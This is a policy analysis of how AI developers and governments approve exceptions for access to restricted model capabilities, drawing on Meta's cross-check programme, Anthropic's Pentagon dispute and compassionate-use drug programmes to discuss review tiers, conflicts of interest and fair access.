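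Critics argue that all this amounts to licensing. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive policy organisation, concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The executive order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it had good reason to treat a request as an instruction.

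The administration has a weaker legal basis for approving customers than for restricting exports. Rozenshtein considered the authority for the June 12 order plausible, but Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully impose a general permit system without a statute, and that the executive order cited none. The approval of OpenAI's American customers therefore depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

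"Licensing" is a fair description of the June releases, when only people whose names the government had cleared could use the models, but it poorly describes the lower tiers of the cyber programmes, where applicants deal only with the developer.

### Should the state approve individual users?

A government may know that a small security firm is a front for a foreign intelligence service, which Anthropic might not discover by checking the firm's registration and certificates. The government can also act for the people an attack would harm, who have no part in the contract between a developer and its customer. If it shared its decisions with developers, an applicant it had refused could not simply go to a rival developer.

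Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) argue in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that governments have a crucial role because companies may lack both the information and the incentives to manage access responsibly. They want governments to support evaluations, coordinate research and consider regulation, which is very different from approving each customer. They also warn that centralising decisions too much could lead to abuse of regulatory power.

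As an example of such abuse, Conner says that without public rules, an administration could decide before an election that the Republican National Committee was a trusted partner and the Democratic National Committee was not, and nobody outside would know. He does not allege that this has happened. A developer could also favour one party, but other developers could still serve the other party. A government decision might bind every developer at once.

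The government may also lack the staff for the work. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the June process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks reported by PYMNTS. He blamed a lack of preparation and a failure to hire experts. OpenAI said the process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI also wanted to sell the model, but its point about defenders still holds because attacks continue while companies wait for approval.

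Secrecy remained a problem after the first releases. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether companies could share those models with foreign governments.

The 2026 approvals had no public criteria, published deadline or published count of refusals. State approval of individual cases can be more transparent. FDA decides on requests for single patients under published regulations, usually within days, and publishes how many it allows. Conner himself accepts that the executive may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, if it comes with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

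The case for state approval is convincing for a few exceptions, such as permission to test attacks on power grids, where secret intelligence could change the decision. Even then, applicants should know the criteria and the deadline, and those refused should be able to appeal to someone who can see the secret evidence. For malware analysis, the government would rarely know anything that justified waiting for its approval.

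### What has changed since 2024

In 2024, before the current access programmes existed, Kembery and Reed found that AI companies decided who got access through procedures that were "ad hoc, opaque, and lacking in empirical substantiation". OpenAI's safety framework, for instance, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted. Kembery and Reed relied on published policies and statements, which are good evidence that the procedures were opaque but weaker evidence that they were ad hoc, since a company may follow rules it doesn't publish.

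They proposed that each developer adopt a "Responsible Access Policy" with at least three parts: tests of what a model can do under different kinds of access, assessments of the risks from different groups of users, and commitments on when to grant or revoke access. The policy would also identify who is accountable for these decisions.

Applicants now know much more than they did, because Anthropic and OpenAI publish tiers and some eligibility criteria, and Anthropic gives target times for its decisions. OpenAI has also published test results showing how its models' behaviour differs with and without particular safeguards, which is close to the first part of the proposal.

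Accountability has improved less. Anthropic asks customers to name an officer in some applications, but its programme rules refer to its own decision-makers only as "we", so an applicant cannot tell whether a safety specialist, a contractor or an automated system read the application. The government's approvals in June were at least as opaque as the company procedures that Kembery and Reed had criticised.

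A developer could fix much of this without publishing employees' names. It could state which team decides at each tier, whether sales staff have any vote, who can overrule a refusal, and whether a person reads every application. Kembery and Reed warn that a policy that exists only on paper could do harm by reducing support for legislation, so the developer would also need to show that its staff followed the policy.

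### An allocation by risk

If a developer received a hypothetical 1,000 applications for cyber exceptions in a month, one authoriser should not decide them all.

| Request | Authoriser | Number | Staff time for each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, such as malware analysis | One trained reviewer | 880 | Half an hour | 440 |
| High risk, such as writing exploits for authorised tests | Two reviewers, who must both sign | 100 | 3 hours per reviewer | 600 |
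| Highest risk, such as attacks on power grid controls | Committee of five, after a government check | 10 | 4 hours per member | 200 |
| Urgent | Duty officer, then two reviewers | 10 | 1 hour, then 3 hours per reviewer | 70 |

The total is 1,310 hours, or about nine people working full time, excluding the government's time. Sending every application to the committee would take 20,000 hours. Giving each one half an hour with a single reviewer would take only 500, but the power grid cases would get no more attention than the malware analysis cases.

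The developer has to sort the applications itself, because applicants would often describe their own work as low risk. In its early October rules, Anthropic asked each organisation for one application and placed the organisation in the highest tier its information supported. A reviewer who cannot tell which row of the table a request belongs in should put it in the stricter one.

A trained reviewer can approve low-risk requests alone, using a written checklist. A supervisor should read a random sample of decisions, including refusals. An AI model can prepare the files, and an account manager can answer questions about the customer.

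For high-risk requests, requiring two reviewers to approve an exception helps only if they judge the request independently. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly approve 10% of dishonest applicants. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve only 1% of those applicants, but if the second reviewer simply trusts the first, the figure stays close to 10%. The second reviewer should therefore reach a view before reading the first's recommendation and work for a different manager.

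Requiring a second signature also means that more honest applicants are refused. If each reviewer would independently refuse 5% of them by mistake, requiring both to approve raises the share refused to 9.75%. When the reviewers disagree, the case should go to a third person instead of being refused automatically. That will let a few more dishonest applicants through, so the third person should have the authority to ask for more evidence.

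For the highest-risk requests, the committee could consist of two of the developer's safety specialists and three outsiders, with the developer's sales staff excluded from the meeting. The developer could go further than Janssen did and promise never to approve a request that the committee had rejected. It should also show the committee a sample of the applications it screened out, since Janssen's screening stopped far more requests than CompAC did.

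**Urgent requests.** Suppose ransomware hits a water company at 11 p.m. on a Saturday. Its security team already has an exception for malware analysis but now needs to test whether an exploit will get past the attackers' locks. Even a two-day review would be too slow. The duty officer telephones a contact whose number is already on file, because the person making the request could be the attacker. If the contact confirms the account, the officer approves exploit testing by two named employees for 48 hours.

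On Monday, two reviewers who were not on duty examine the decision and what the employees did with the access. They can extend the permission, end it or report a problem. They cannot retrieve an exploit that the model has already written, so the officer needs strict limits beforehand. The officer should be able to approve access only for organisations that the developer has already verified, and never for the highest-risk work. The second limit also protects the officer, who can tell an angry chief executive that someone else makes that decision. For the highest-risk cases, the developer can keep two committee members on call, as CompAC's chair and deputy were.

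A hospital that has never applied may face the same attack on the same night. The duty officer should not approve the hospital over the telephone, because a criminal could tell the same story and the officer would have no earlier file to check it against. The officer can instead refer the hospital to a security firm already approved to work for clients.

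## Managing conflicts of interest and pressure from powerful customers

A large bank and a six-person testing firm may send a developer equally good evidence for the same exception. The developer loses little by refusing the firm, but if it refuses the bank, it may lose millions of dollars in other business and hear from the bank's chief executive. Anyone who judges a request and also gains or loses by the answer has a conflict of interest, and in most exception processes nearly everyone involved has one.

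### Who gains from a yes and who gains from a no

| Party | Gains from a yes | Gains from a no | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Sells access and keeps the customer | Avoids blame for misuse | Lenient with large customers, strict with small ones |
| Sales staff | Commission and renewed contracts | Almost nothing | Describe the customer too favourably |
| Safety reviewer | Very little | Avoids blame for a bad approval | Refuses borderline cases |
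| Applicant | Gets the work done | Almost nothing | Overstates the need and plays down the risk |
| Drug company | Helps a patient and avoids public anger | Protects its supplies and its trial record | Refuses, unless the case becomes famous |
| Physician | A chance for one patient | Spares that patient side effects | Gives little weight to future patients |
| Government | Stronger tools for its own agencies | Keeps the same tools from its enemies | Wants loose rules for itself and tight ones for others |

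In medicine, these interests partly offset each other because different people hold them. The physician pushes for the drug, the company often resists, and the FDA, which has no drug to sell, reviews whatever the two agree on. An AI developer both wants to sell and fears blame, and for most exceptions nobody outside the company reviews the result.

A simple calculation shows how far each interest can bend a decision. Let *p* be the chance that an applicant is dishonest, *G* the decision-maker's gain from approving an honest applicant, and *L* their loss from approving a dishonest one. Approving pays if (1 − *p*) × *G* is greater than *p* × *L*, so *p* has to be below

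*G* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose a developer loses 99 units if it approves a dishonest customer and gains 1 unit if it approves an honest, ordinary one. It should approve the ordinary customer only if the chance of dishonesty is below 1%. For a customer worth 10 units the limit rises to about 9%, and for one worth 100 it rises to about 50%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same evidence can lead to different decisions for different customers. The decision also depends on the incentives of the person making it. A salesperson who keeps the commission even if the customer turns out to be a criminal has nothing to lose and would approve anybody, while a safety reviewer who gets no credit for good approvals would refuse anyone who raised the slightest doubt.

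Some leniency towards large customers is reasonable, because a security flaw at a big bank exposes more people than one at a small shop. But revenue is a poor measure of how many people an exception would protect, since a volunteer who maintains widely used free software pays the AI developer nothing.

### Meta's cross-check programme

The closest precedent from a technology company is cross-check, a programme that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, started in 2013. Meta normally removed a post once its systems or staff found that it broke the rules, but if the user was on a cross-check list, Meta left the post up while other reviewers looked at it again. A post could go through five reviews, the last by the company's global leadership, and it stayed up for good once any reviewer found no violation.

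Meta needed a way to catch mistakes because it was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules, and even 99% accuracy would have meant a million errors a day. A second review could prevent the removal of a war reporter's footage that a filter had misclassified as terrorist propaganda.

The lists grew with little control. According to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*, most employees could add a name until September 2020, and by October 2021 the lists covered about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages. The lists included politicians, journalists and human rights defenders, but also high-value advertisers, whom Meta listed partly "to protect revenue". In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal revealed how the programme worked by publishing documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. Platformer's *The real scandal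 inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes one of these documents, a 2019 internal review that called the favouritism "not publicly defensible".

Meta then asked for advice from the Oversight Board, a body it funds to review its content decisions. In December 2022 the Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* concluded that Meta had designed cross-check more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights. The criteria for listing an account included how much it spent or earned on Meta's platforms and how senior an executive would have to deal with the complaint if Meta removed something by mistake. Meta gave its "extremely high severity" tag to accounts whose complaints might reach the chief executive or chief operating officer.

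The United States and Canada accounted for 42% of the posts that went through the list-based review and 20% of the listed accounts, but only 9% of Facebook's monthly users. They were also Meta's most lucrative market, with revenue per person about 12 times as high as in Asia-Pacific. These figures don't prove that revenue caused the imbalance, because North America may have more famous accounts. But Meta had a dedicated team to make sure eligible government officials were on the lists, and no comparable system for finding journalists or dissidents.

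Meta took more than five days on average to decide on a listed user's post, about 12 days for the United States and about 17 for Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Most people see a post soon after it appears, so a late removal achieves little. The Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, and they stayed up for over a day and drew 56 million views. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. It removed the post but did not disable his account, the normal penalty, and it later announced a streaming deal with him. The order of events doesn't show that the deal was connected to the penalty, but Meta would not have faced that question if it had followed its ordinary rule.

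Meta judged its cross-check programme by the overturn rate, the share of flagged posts that turned out to break no rule. The rate varied between 30% and 90% over a year. At 90%, the extra review mostly protected legitimate posts, but at 30% it kept up seven posts that broke the rules for every three that didn't. Meta gave the Oversight Board no data on whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than its ordinary decisions.

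Cross-check mostly delayed enforcement and gave users a more careful review, whereas an AI exception gives them permission. Meta's "technical corrections" were more like an AI exception. Each correction automatically stopped Meta from enforcing a particular rule against a particular account, and Meta applied about a thousand a day. Meta admitted that different teams had added different corrections to the same account, so some accounts had escaped many kinds of enforcement although nobody had decided they should. An AI developer could make the same mistake if its cyber and biology teams each exempted a customer without seeing the other's decision.

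### What Meta agreed to and what it did

The Board made 32 recommendations. In March 2023, Meta promised to carry out 11 fully and 15 in part, said it was still assessing one, and rejected five.

Meta was most guarded in its replies about business influence. The Board wanted Meta to keep business considerations out of reviews that affected human rights or the public interest. Meta answered that these "will always be inherent" to its operations, and that all its teams eventually report to the same leaders. It agreed to separate business accounts from human rights accounts "wherever possible". The Board also wanted at least two employees from different teams to approve each new name. Meta accepted the aim but preferred training and yearly checks, because a second approver would take staff away from urgent cases.

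Meta refused to let users apply for the lists, arguing that dishonest people would flood or manipulate the system. It also refused to mark listed politicians and business partners publicly, since doing so would show attackers which accounts to target. The second objection has some force for AI exceptions too, because a public list of every company permitted to generate exploits would help anyone looking for an account to steal.

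Meta made some of the promised changes quickly. By mid-2023, it had cut the list of technical corrections by 55% and cleared the backlog of posts from listed accounts, according to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*. For 90% of the cases created in the first half of that year, resolution time was 96% shorter than in the previous half-year.

Meta has acted much more slowly on the recommendations about who gets onto the lists. The Board had asked for specialised teams, free of political and economic influence, to assess candidates. In its report for the second half of 2024, Meta moved this recommendation from "implementing in part" back to "assessing feasibility" because it had reassigned the regional staff to review posts. A year later, Meta was still assessing whether to separate business accounts from human rights accounts, three years after the Board listed that first among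 its substantive recommendations. However, Meta had begun a check of the government and civic list by specialists outside the teams that chose the names, and had completed the work on yearly audits.

Clearing a backlog takes money and staff, while splitting the lists would mean telling some large advertisers that they no longer get priority. That may explain the difference in speed, although reorganising several departments is also harder than hiring reviewers. Meta has meanwhile looked for ways to extend cross-check to more users, and its *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* describes a March 2025 consultation on this. Giving everyone a second review would remove the favouritism without anyone having to decide who deserves one, just as improving a classifier removes the need for many AI exceptions.

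### Contractual exceptions for governments

A government is the most powerful customer a developer can have. In June 2024, Anthropic announced exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action in time for diplomacy to prevent it. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship, and malicious cyber operations. It promised to evaluate the partnerships regularly, and at first it limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, below the level under which it launched Claude Opus 4 the following year.

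Anthropic's announcement is fairly specific about the purposes it permits but much less specific about which agencies qualify. A clause in the usage policy lets Anthropic judge whether a contract's safeguards are adequate, so the company decides whether its own sales are safe, and a large contract gives it a reason to say yes. Anthropic can also use the clause to refuse a contract, and the events of 2026 suggest that it was willing to.

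### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two sides then failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that they would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

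In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to back down. The designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on Pentagon work, so Anthropic risked losing that contractor business as well as the original contract.

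The department had relied on two separate legal provisions, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In August a federal judge in California ruled against one designation. She found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work that the department thought was authorised by contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling left the Pentagon free to keep excluding Claude. Anthropic said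 it disagreed and was considering further review.

The Pentagon's argument is strongest on reliability. A commander who depends on a system during an operation cannot have its maker decide halfway through that the operation is unacceptable. Unlike a software company, an elected government also answers to courts and voters for how it uses force. On the other side, a mistake in either of the two uses Anthropic objected to could kill people or expose a whole population to surveillance, and "lawful" may cover a great deal if legislators haven't yet considered what AI makes possible. Anthropic had also said publicly in 2024 that its government exceptions did not extend to the design or use of weapons, so at least part of its position was not new.

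An "all lawful purposes" clause lets the customer's lawyers decide the limits on use, while Anthropic's adequacy clause lets the supplier decide them. A contract could avoid both problems by listing the permitted and forbidden uses and naming a third party to settle disagreements. The supplier could also promise not to alter the model during an operation, which would address the fear Katsas described without permitting every lawful use.

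The government that punished Anthropic also helps the company review applicants for the top tier of its cyber programme, and in June it ordered the company to cut off foreign users of two models. A developer in this position may reasonably fear that if it refuses the government as a customer, the government will retaliate as a regulator. The California ruling supports that fear, because the judge found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising its views on the use of AI. Smaller developers could not easily afford two lawsuits to find out whether they could safely refuse.

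### Testing the remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy but usually the weakest. Janssen paid CompAC's administrative costs, and only some of the committee's members took payment. Readers can consider those facts when judging the committee's results. But an applicant who learns that a reviewer's bonus depends on sales can do little except complain. Reviewers should therefore declare their interests to whoever assigns the files, because that person can give a file to someone else.

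Recusal, in which a person with an interest steps aside, works well for private interests. A reviewer who used to work for the applicant or owns its shares can hand the file to a colleague. CompAC avoided some conflicts before recusal was needed by choosing patient representatives with no connection to multiple myeloma, the disease the drug treated. Recusal does not help when everyone shares the interest. If all of a developer's employees own its shares, they all gain from a large contract, and a strict recusal rule would leave nobody to decide.

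Keeping sales staff out of approvals removes the most direct financial pressure, but Meta's experience suggests that the separation has to extend to senior leaders. Meta's operations staff assessed candidates for three of its six lists, while its legal and partnerships teams assessed the other three. Even where the teams were separate, difficult cases could go to leaders responsible for both revenue and the rules. A developer's chief executive will always be responsible for revenue, but the developer can require anyone who overrules a reviewer to record their name and reason in writing. This would discourage most executives from overruling a reviewer just because a customer spends a lot of money.

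Outside members can refuse an important customer without risking their jobs. But they are too slow for routine requests, and they may have conflicts of their own. The people best able to judge an application for offensive security work often run security firms, so they may compete with the applicant or sell to it. Outside members therefore need the same recusal rules as employees.

Fixed pay for reviewers sets both *G* and *L* to zero in financial terms. The developer should not pay them more for approving contracts, clearing files quickly, or a year without incidents, because each bonus would bias decisions in a predictable direction. However, fixed pay doesn't remove the fear of dismissal after a bad approval, and it gives a careless reviewer no reason to improve. Managers have to judge reviewers on whether the evidence supported the decision at the time, even when an approved customer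 later misbehaves.

OpenAI tells customers of its Daybreak programme that "a commercial agreement or purchase alone does not guarantee access". This rule is useful because an account manager can truthfully tell a customer that buying more will not guarantee approval. But the word "alone" leaves open whether a large contract can still improve a customer's chances. A developer could test this by taking 50 approved files from large customers and 50 from small ones, removing the names and spending figures, and asking new reviewers to decide them again. If the new reviewers approved 40 of the large customers' files and 48 of the small customers', the first reviewers had probably favoured large customers. Approving 40 from each group would probably mean only that the new reviewers were stricter.

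A public count of exceptions lets outsiders see whether the programme is growing and whom it serves, without naming any account that an attacker could target. The developer has to publish actual numbers, not only percentage changes. The announcement that Meta had cut its technical corrections by 55% did not give the size of the list, which could have fallen from 100 accounts to 45 or from 10,000 to 4,500. A total can also hide favouritism. Suppose a developer approves 900 of 1,000 applications, made up of 198 of 200 from large customers (99%) and 702 of 800 from others (88%). The gap could have an innocent cause, such as better paperwork, but a reader who saw only the total would not know it existed. The developer should also publish how often executives overruled reviewers, and in which direction. It could include secret government contracts in the count without describing them.

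The written override and the comparison of files with names removed seem the most valuable of these measures. They address pressure from the company's leaders, which disclosure and recusal do little to reduce. A developer could also introduce these two measures without waiting for a law or an outside audit.

### Whether a company can pay for an independent committee

CompAC and the Oversight Board each took money from the company it advised. That gives members a reason to be agreeable, because the company may stop paying if it dislikes their advice. But members can resist this pressure, as the Board did in its opinion on cross-check. It told Meta publicly that the programme served the company's business interests, and that Meta's statements about applying the same policies to everyone were misleading.

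Meta's Oversight Board found it harder to get information from the company than to speak freely. Meta fully answered 58 of the Board's 74 questions, partly answered 11 and left five unanswered. The Board repeatedly asked for the list of protected accounts, and after almost five months it received limited data with the identities removed. Meta cited users' privacy, but the Board had legal advice that Meta could have disclosed more. The Board therefore had to judge whether the list was fair without seeing who was on it.

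The Oversight Board also had no power to impose its recommendations. Its *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* states that Meta had implemented, was working on, or said it already did 74% of the 317 recommendations the Board had made since 2021. That is a generous measure of the Board's influence, because it includes unfinished work and things Meta said it was already doing. Verfassungsblog's *Articulating Legitimacy through Policy Recommendations* (2022), an essay on the Board's opinion, adds that the Board's own structure repeats some of the design choices it criticised in cross-check.

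CompAC was in a similar position. It probably judged each case as independently as a company-funded body can, because New York University chose its members. But Janssen controlled which cases reached the committee, and it never received a recommendation that seriously tested its willingness to follow advice.

A committee can form its own opinions while the developer controls what it sees and whether its advice has any effect. An AI developer that wanted a more independent committee could pay a university several years of the committee's costs in advance, let the university appoint members for fixed terms, and give them access to any application they asked for. It could also allow the committee to announce, without naming the customer, each time the developer approved an exception against its advice. The developer could still let the funding lapse if it disliked the results, but it would have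 to do so publicly.

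## Making access to exceptions fair

A developer can judge every application impartially and still serve mostly large, well-connected organisations, because many people who qualify never apply. To benefit from an exception, someone has to learn that it exists, be able to apply, meet the criteria, get approval, and get the exception to work. People drop out at every step, but a developer's approval rate measures only the approval step.

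### The application gap

Suppose 1,000 employees of large companies and 1,000 independent workers are equally eligible for an exception. Two hundred of the employees apply, but only 20 of the independent workers do. The developer approves 95% of the applicants in each group.

| | Employees of large companies | Independent workers |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applied | 200 | 20 |
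| Approved | 190 | 19 |
| Approved, as a share of applicants | 95% | 95% |
| Approved, as a share of eligible people | 19% | 1.9% |

An eligible employee is ten times as likely as an eligible independent worker to get the exception, even though reviewers approve both groups at the same rate and may well treat them alike. Approving every applicant would hardly change this, since it would help only ten more employees and one more independent worker. If 200 independent workers applied and the developer still approved 95% of them, 171 more independent workers would get the exception than do now.

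A developer knows how many people applied but not how many were eligible. It could roughly estimate how many were eligible by counting the accounts that its cyber classifier repeatedly blocks in each country, then check how many of those accounts applied. Some of those accounts will belong to attackers, and some users will have found another tool. Still, if a country has 5,000 repeatedly blocked accounts and three applications, the developer should find out why.

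### Who hears about compassionate use

A patient can rarely get an unapproved drug unless her doctor knows how to ask for it. In *National landscape assessment of academic medical center support for expanded access*, Gravelin, Adamo and colleagues (2022) surveyed 47 American medical centres, nearly all of which had federal grants for research support. The centres most often named physicians' unfamiliarity with the process as an obstacle, although 39 of the 44 that answered the question offered help with it. Thirteen centres with exact figures for 2018 reported 199 single-patient uses, roughly a tenth of the number FDA received nationwide that year. Doctors at ordinary hospitals probably know less about the process, since they have fewer such cases and less help.

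Doctors elsewhere have the same difficulty. Three of the Dutch physicians interviewed for *The Role of Physicians in Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs* had never heard of the procedure for requesting a drug for a named patient. Even doctors who know about it may not mention it. *Do Physicians Have a Duty to Discuss Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs* warns that if doctors have no duty to raise the subject, the patients who hear about it may be those whom existing inequalities favour. A patient who hasn't read about a drug may never learn that they could ask for it.

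Mayer, Brajcich and colleagues (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparity in Approach for Pediatric Intensive Care Unit Research*, followed 3,154 children and found lower rates of consent to research for Black children. About half of the difference arose because researchers approached their families less often. Research participation is different from compassionate use, but the finding suggests that people who don't apply may still be interested.

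### Who receives the drugs

Most studies of compassionate use cover only the patients who received a drug, so they can't show who missed out. *Racial and Socioeconomic Equity of Tecovirimat Treatment during the 2022 Mpox Emergency* (Lash, Latham and colleagues, 2023) could compare treated and untreated patients because New York City recorded every resident who tested positive for mpox. Doctors could prescribe the antiviral tecovirimat through expanded access. Among the 3,740 people with mpox, 38.8% of white patients received it, compared with 31.3% of Black patients and 31.0% of Hispanic patients. If Black and Hispanic patients had received the drug at the same rate as white patients, about 180 more of them would have been treated.

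In New York, the share of patients who received the drug varied little with neighbourhood poverty, from 30.6% to 33.9%. The city had the drug delivered free to patients' homes, helped doctors with the requirements, and found another prescriber if a patient's own doctor couldn't meet them. These measures may have closed an income gap, although Lash and colleagues had no comparison group without them. The racial gap remained, possibly in part because regulatory problems kept the city's own sexual health clinics, which serve many Black and Hispanic men, from prescribing the drug until mid-September. The study did not adjust for how ill patients were or whether they wanted treatment.

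In King County, Washington, 67% of 465 mpox patients received tecovirimat, and *Association of Tecovirimat Therapy With Mpox Symptom Improvement* reports no difference by race or ethnicity. But only 45 of those patients were Black, so a gap as large as New York's could easily have gone undetected.

There is much less evidence on language and insurance. *Retrospective evaluation of single patient investigational new drug (IND) requests* (Shulman, Kiwinda and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 12 years of requests from a children's cancer centre in Boston. The FDA approved all 56. Of the patients who then received treatment, 80% were white, close to the 77% among all the centre's patients. English was the main language of 92%, and 77% had private insurance, but the study gives no comparable figures for the centre's other patients. Every child in the study had already reached a leading cancer hospital,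 which may be the hardest step for a poor family.

Gravelin, Wright and colleagues (2025) found, in *Neighborhood characteristics of expanded access patients at an academic referral center*, that compassionate use patients at the University of Michigan lived in neighbourhoods with a median income about 20% lower than those of the hospital's other patients from the surrounding county. The researchers had expected them to come from richer areas. The compassionate use patients' neighbourhoods were also whiter and more rural. However, these patients came from all over Michigan, while the comparison group came from one suburban county, so much of the difference may be between that county and the rest of the state.

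The widest access came from a programme that spared individual doctors most of the paperwork. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors who wanted to use plasma from recovered patients had to apply separately for each patient, and one New York institution filed 45 applications in two weeks. The national programme that replaced these applications had one website, a single ethics board for all hospitals, and a consent form in eight languages. It enrolled 105,717 patients at 2,211 hospitals in under five months (Senefeld, Johnson and colleagues, 2021, *Access to and safety of COVID-19 convalescent plasma in the United States*). About 78% of the hospitals were not major teaching hospitals.

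Of the patients in the plasma programme, 37.2% were Hispanic and 46.4% were recorded as a race other than white, though nearly half of the latter were listed as "other or unknown". Racial groups enrolled roughly in proportion to their share of the population. But Covid-19 hit minority communities harder, so equal enrolment per resident could still have meant less access per sick person. The study had no control group, so it shows that the programme reached many people but not that the plasma helped them.

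Approval does not always lead to treatment. In Boston, eight of the 56 approved patients never received the drug, six of them because they had become too ill. The FDA's median review took one day, but the median time from application to first dose was 24 days. Cost can also be a barrier. *Equity and capacity to benefit from early access to medicines schemes* (Edwards, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies usually supply the drug free, but patients may have to pay for the extra tests and monitoring.

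### The campaign for Josh Hardy

Some families who are refused take their case to the public. In March 2014, seven-year-old Josh Hardy was in intensive care in Memphis with a viral infection he had caught during cancer treatment. His doctors asked Chimerix, a company with 55 employees, for its experimental antiviral brincidofovir, and the company refused. Hobson (2016), in *The Accidental Ethicist*, reports that Chimerix had closed its compassionate use programme after government funding ran out in 2012, and had since refused hundreds of requests.

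On March 6, Josh's mother asked for help on Facebook. CNN covered the story three days later. On March 10, according to Hobson, Chimerix's leaders got 3,000 phone calls and 15,000 emails, including threats. On the evening of March 11, the company announced a new trial in which every patient would receive the drug. According to BioCentury's *Chimerix, FDA agree on trial for brincidofovir* (2014), it was to enrol 20 patients, starting with Josh. He recovered. Kenneth Moch, the chief executive, spent the night of the announcement in a hotel under guard and lost his job within a month.

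Moch objected to the campaign mainly because he thought a small company could help more people by getting the drug approved than by treating them one at a time. "It wasn't about saving Josh Hardy; it was about saving many Joshes," he told Hobson. He also asked how a company that said yes to one patient could say no to the others. Fierce Biotech's *Chimerix started the week as a punching bag* quotes him, days after the announcement, saying that requests were still arriving for many different viruses and that the company would "sadly need to remain focused" on its trials.

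Caplan, who later chaired CompAC, objected that Josh had advantages other patients lacked. He was cute and owned a puppy, his hospital knew which drugs were in development, and his parents were good on television. An older patient with the same infection and a less informed doctor might have had just as strong a medical case.

These advantages seem to help online campaigns in general. *Going “social” to access experimental and potentially life-saving treatment* examined 23 campaigns for unapproved drugs, most of them for cancer patients. Their petitions gathered between 448 and 525,738 signatures. The campaigns with more than 100,000 signatures combined a petition with active Facebook and Twitter accounts and a blog, website or video about the patient, while the smaller ones often relied on the petition alone. The number of signatures therefore depends heavily on how much time and skill a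 family has for publicity.

The Hardy campaign did help other patients, because Chimerix opened a trial instead of sending the drug to Josh alone. By August 2015 the trial had enrolled 200 people. Fewer than 40% of the first 85 had died, compared with reported death rates of up to 80% for the infection. The comparison is weak, however, because the trial had no control group. Richard Plotkin, a retired lawyer who had promised to get Josh the drug or "destroy Chimerix", later decided he also had a duty to the children who would have lost out if he had ruined the company.

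An AI developer could face similar pressure if it refused a security researcher with half a million followers who then complained publicly. If the complaint reveals a bad criterion, the developer should change it for everyone and review earlier refusals based on it. If the developer granted only this researcher's request, other applicants would learn that publicity works better than evidence.

### The Novartis lottery

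A lottery removes the advantage of a good publicity campaign. In 2020, the drug company Novartis used a lottery to allocate Zolgensma, a single-infusion gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that kills the nerve cells controlling the muscles. According to *Combination Therapy with Nusinersen and Onasemnogene Abeparvovec-xioi in Spinal Muscular Atrophy*, the programme offered 100 doses that year to children under two in countries that had not yet approved the therapy.

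Novartis said that it could not make more doses and that it gave priority to countries where the therapy was approved or soon would be. Miller (2022), in *Allokation von einmalig zu applizierenden Arzneimitteln bei Kindern in globalen Compassionate Use-Programmen*, reports that an ethics committee set up by the company proposed the lottery and that an outside firm was to run it blind.

Several European health ministries jointly expressed strong reservations about Novartis's draw, arguing that deciding a patient's fate by lottery overlooked human dignity. Other critics accused Novartis of avoiding responsibility for a hard choice. They also said the draw ignored differences between the children and could lead families to see one another as rivals. Most countries allowed the programme anyway, usually because nobody had a more workable method.

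Miller went through the alternatives and found problems with each:

- **First come, first served** would favour families with good internet access and doctors who already worked with Novartis.
- **Sickest first** would require a scale of urgency that specialists had not agreed on, and doctors might exaggerate symptoms to help their patients.
- **Youngest first** would favour rich countries, which can diagnose the disease earlier.

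Miller suggests choosing children by urgency, chance of success and willingness to take part in research, and requiring companies to consult an independent panel. This takes more account of individual children than a lottery does, but it involves difficult choices. For example, if urgency depended on whether a child could get another drug, children in Germany would be excluded because one was already approved there, even though Germany had specialist centres well prepared to give the gene therapy.

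A lottery is easiest to defend when the candidates are about equally suitable. CompAC rejected a lottery because its patients' health differed too much. Even a random draw is fair only to those who enter it, and a child whose doctors did not recognise the disease before her second birthday had no chance of being chosen.

AI developers will seldom need a lottery, because granting one user an exception does not stop them from granting another. A lottery could help when a new programme has a limited number of places. Filling them in order of arrival would favour people who follow the company's announcements, much as Edwards and colleagues expect first come, first served to favour "knowledgeable patients with significant social capital". The developer could instead accept applications for a month, check them all, and choose at random from those that qualify.

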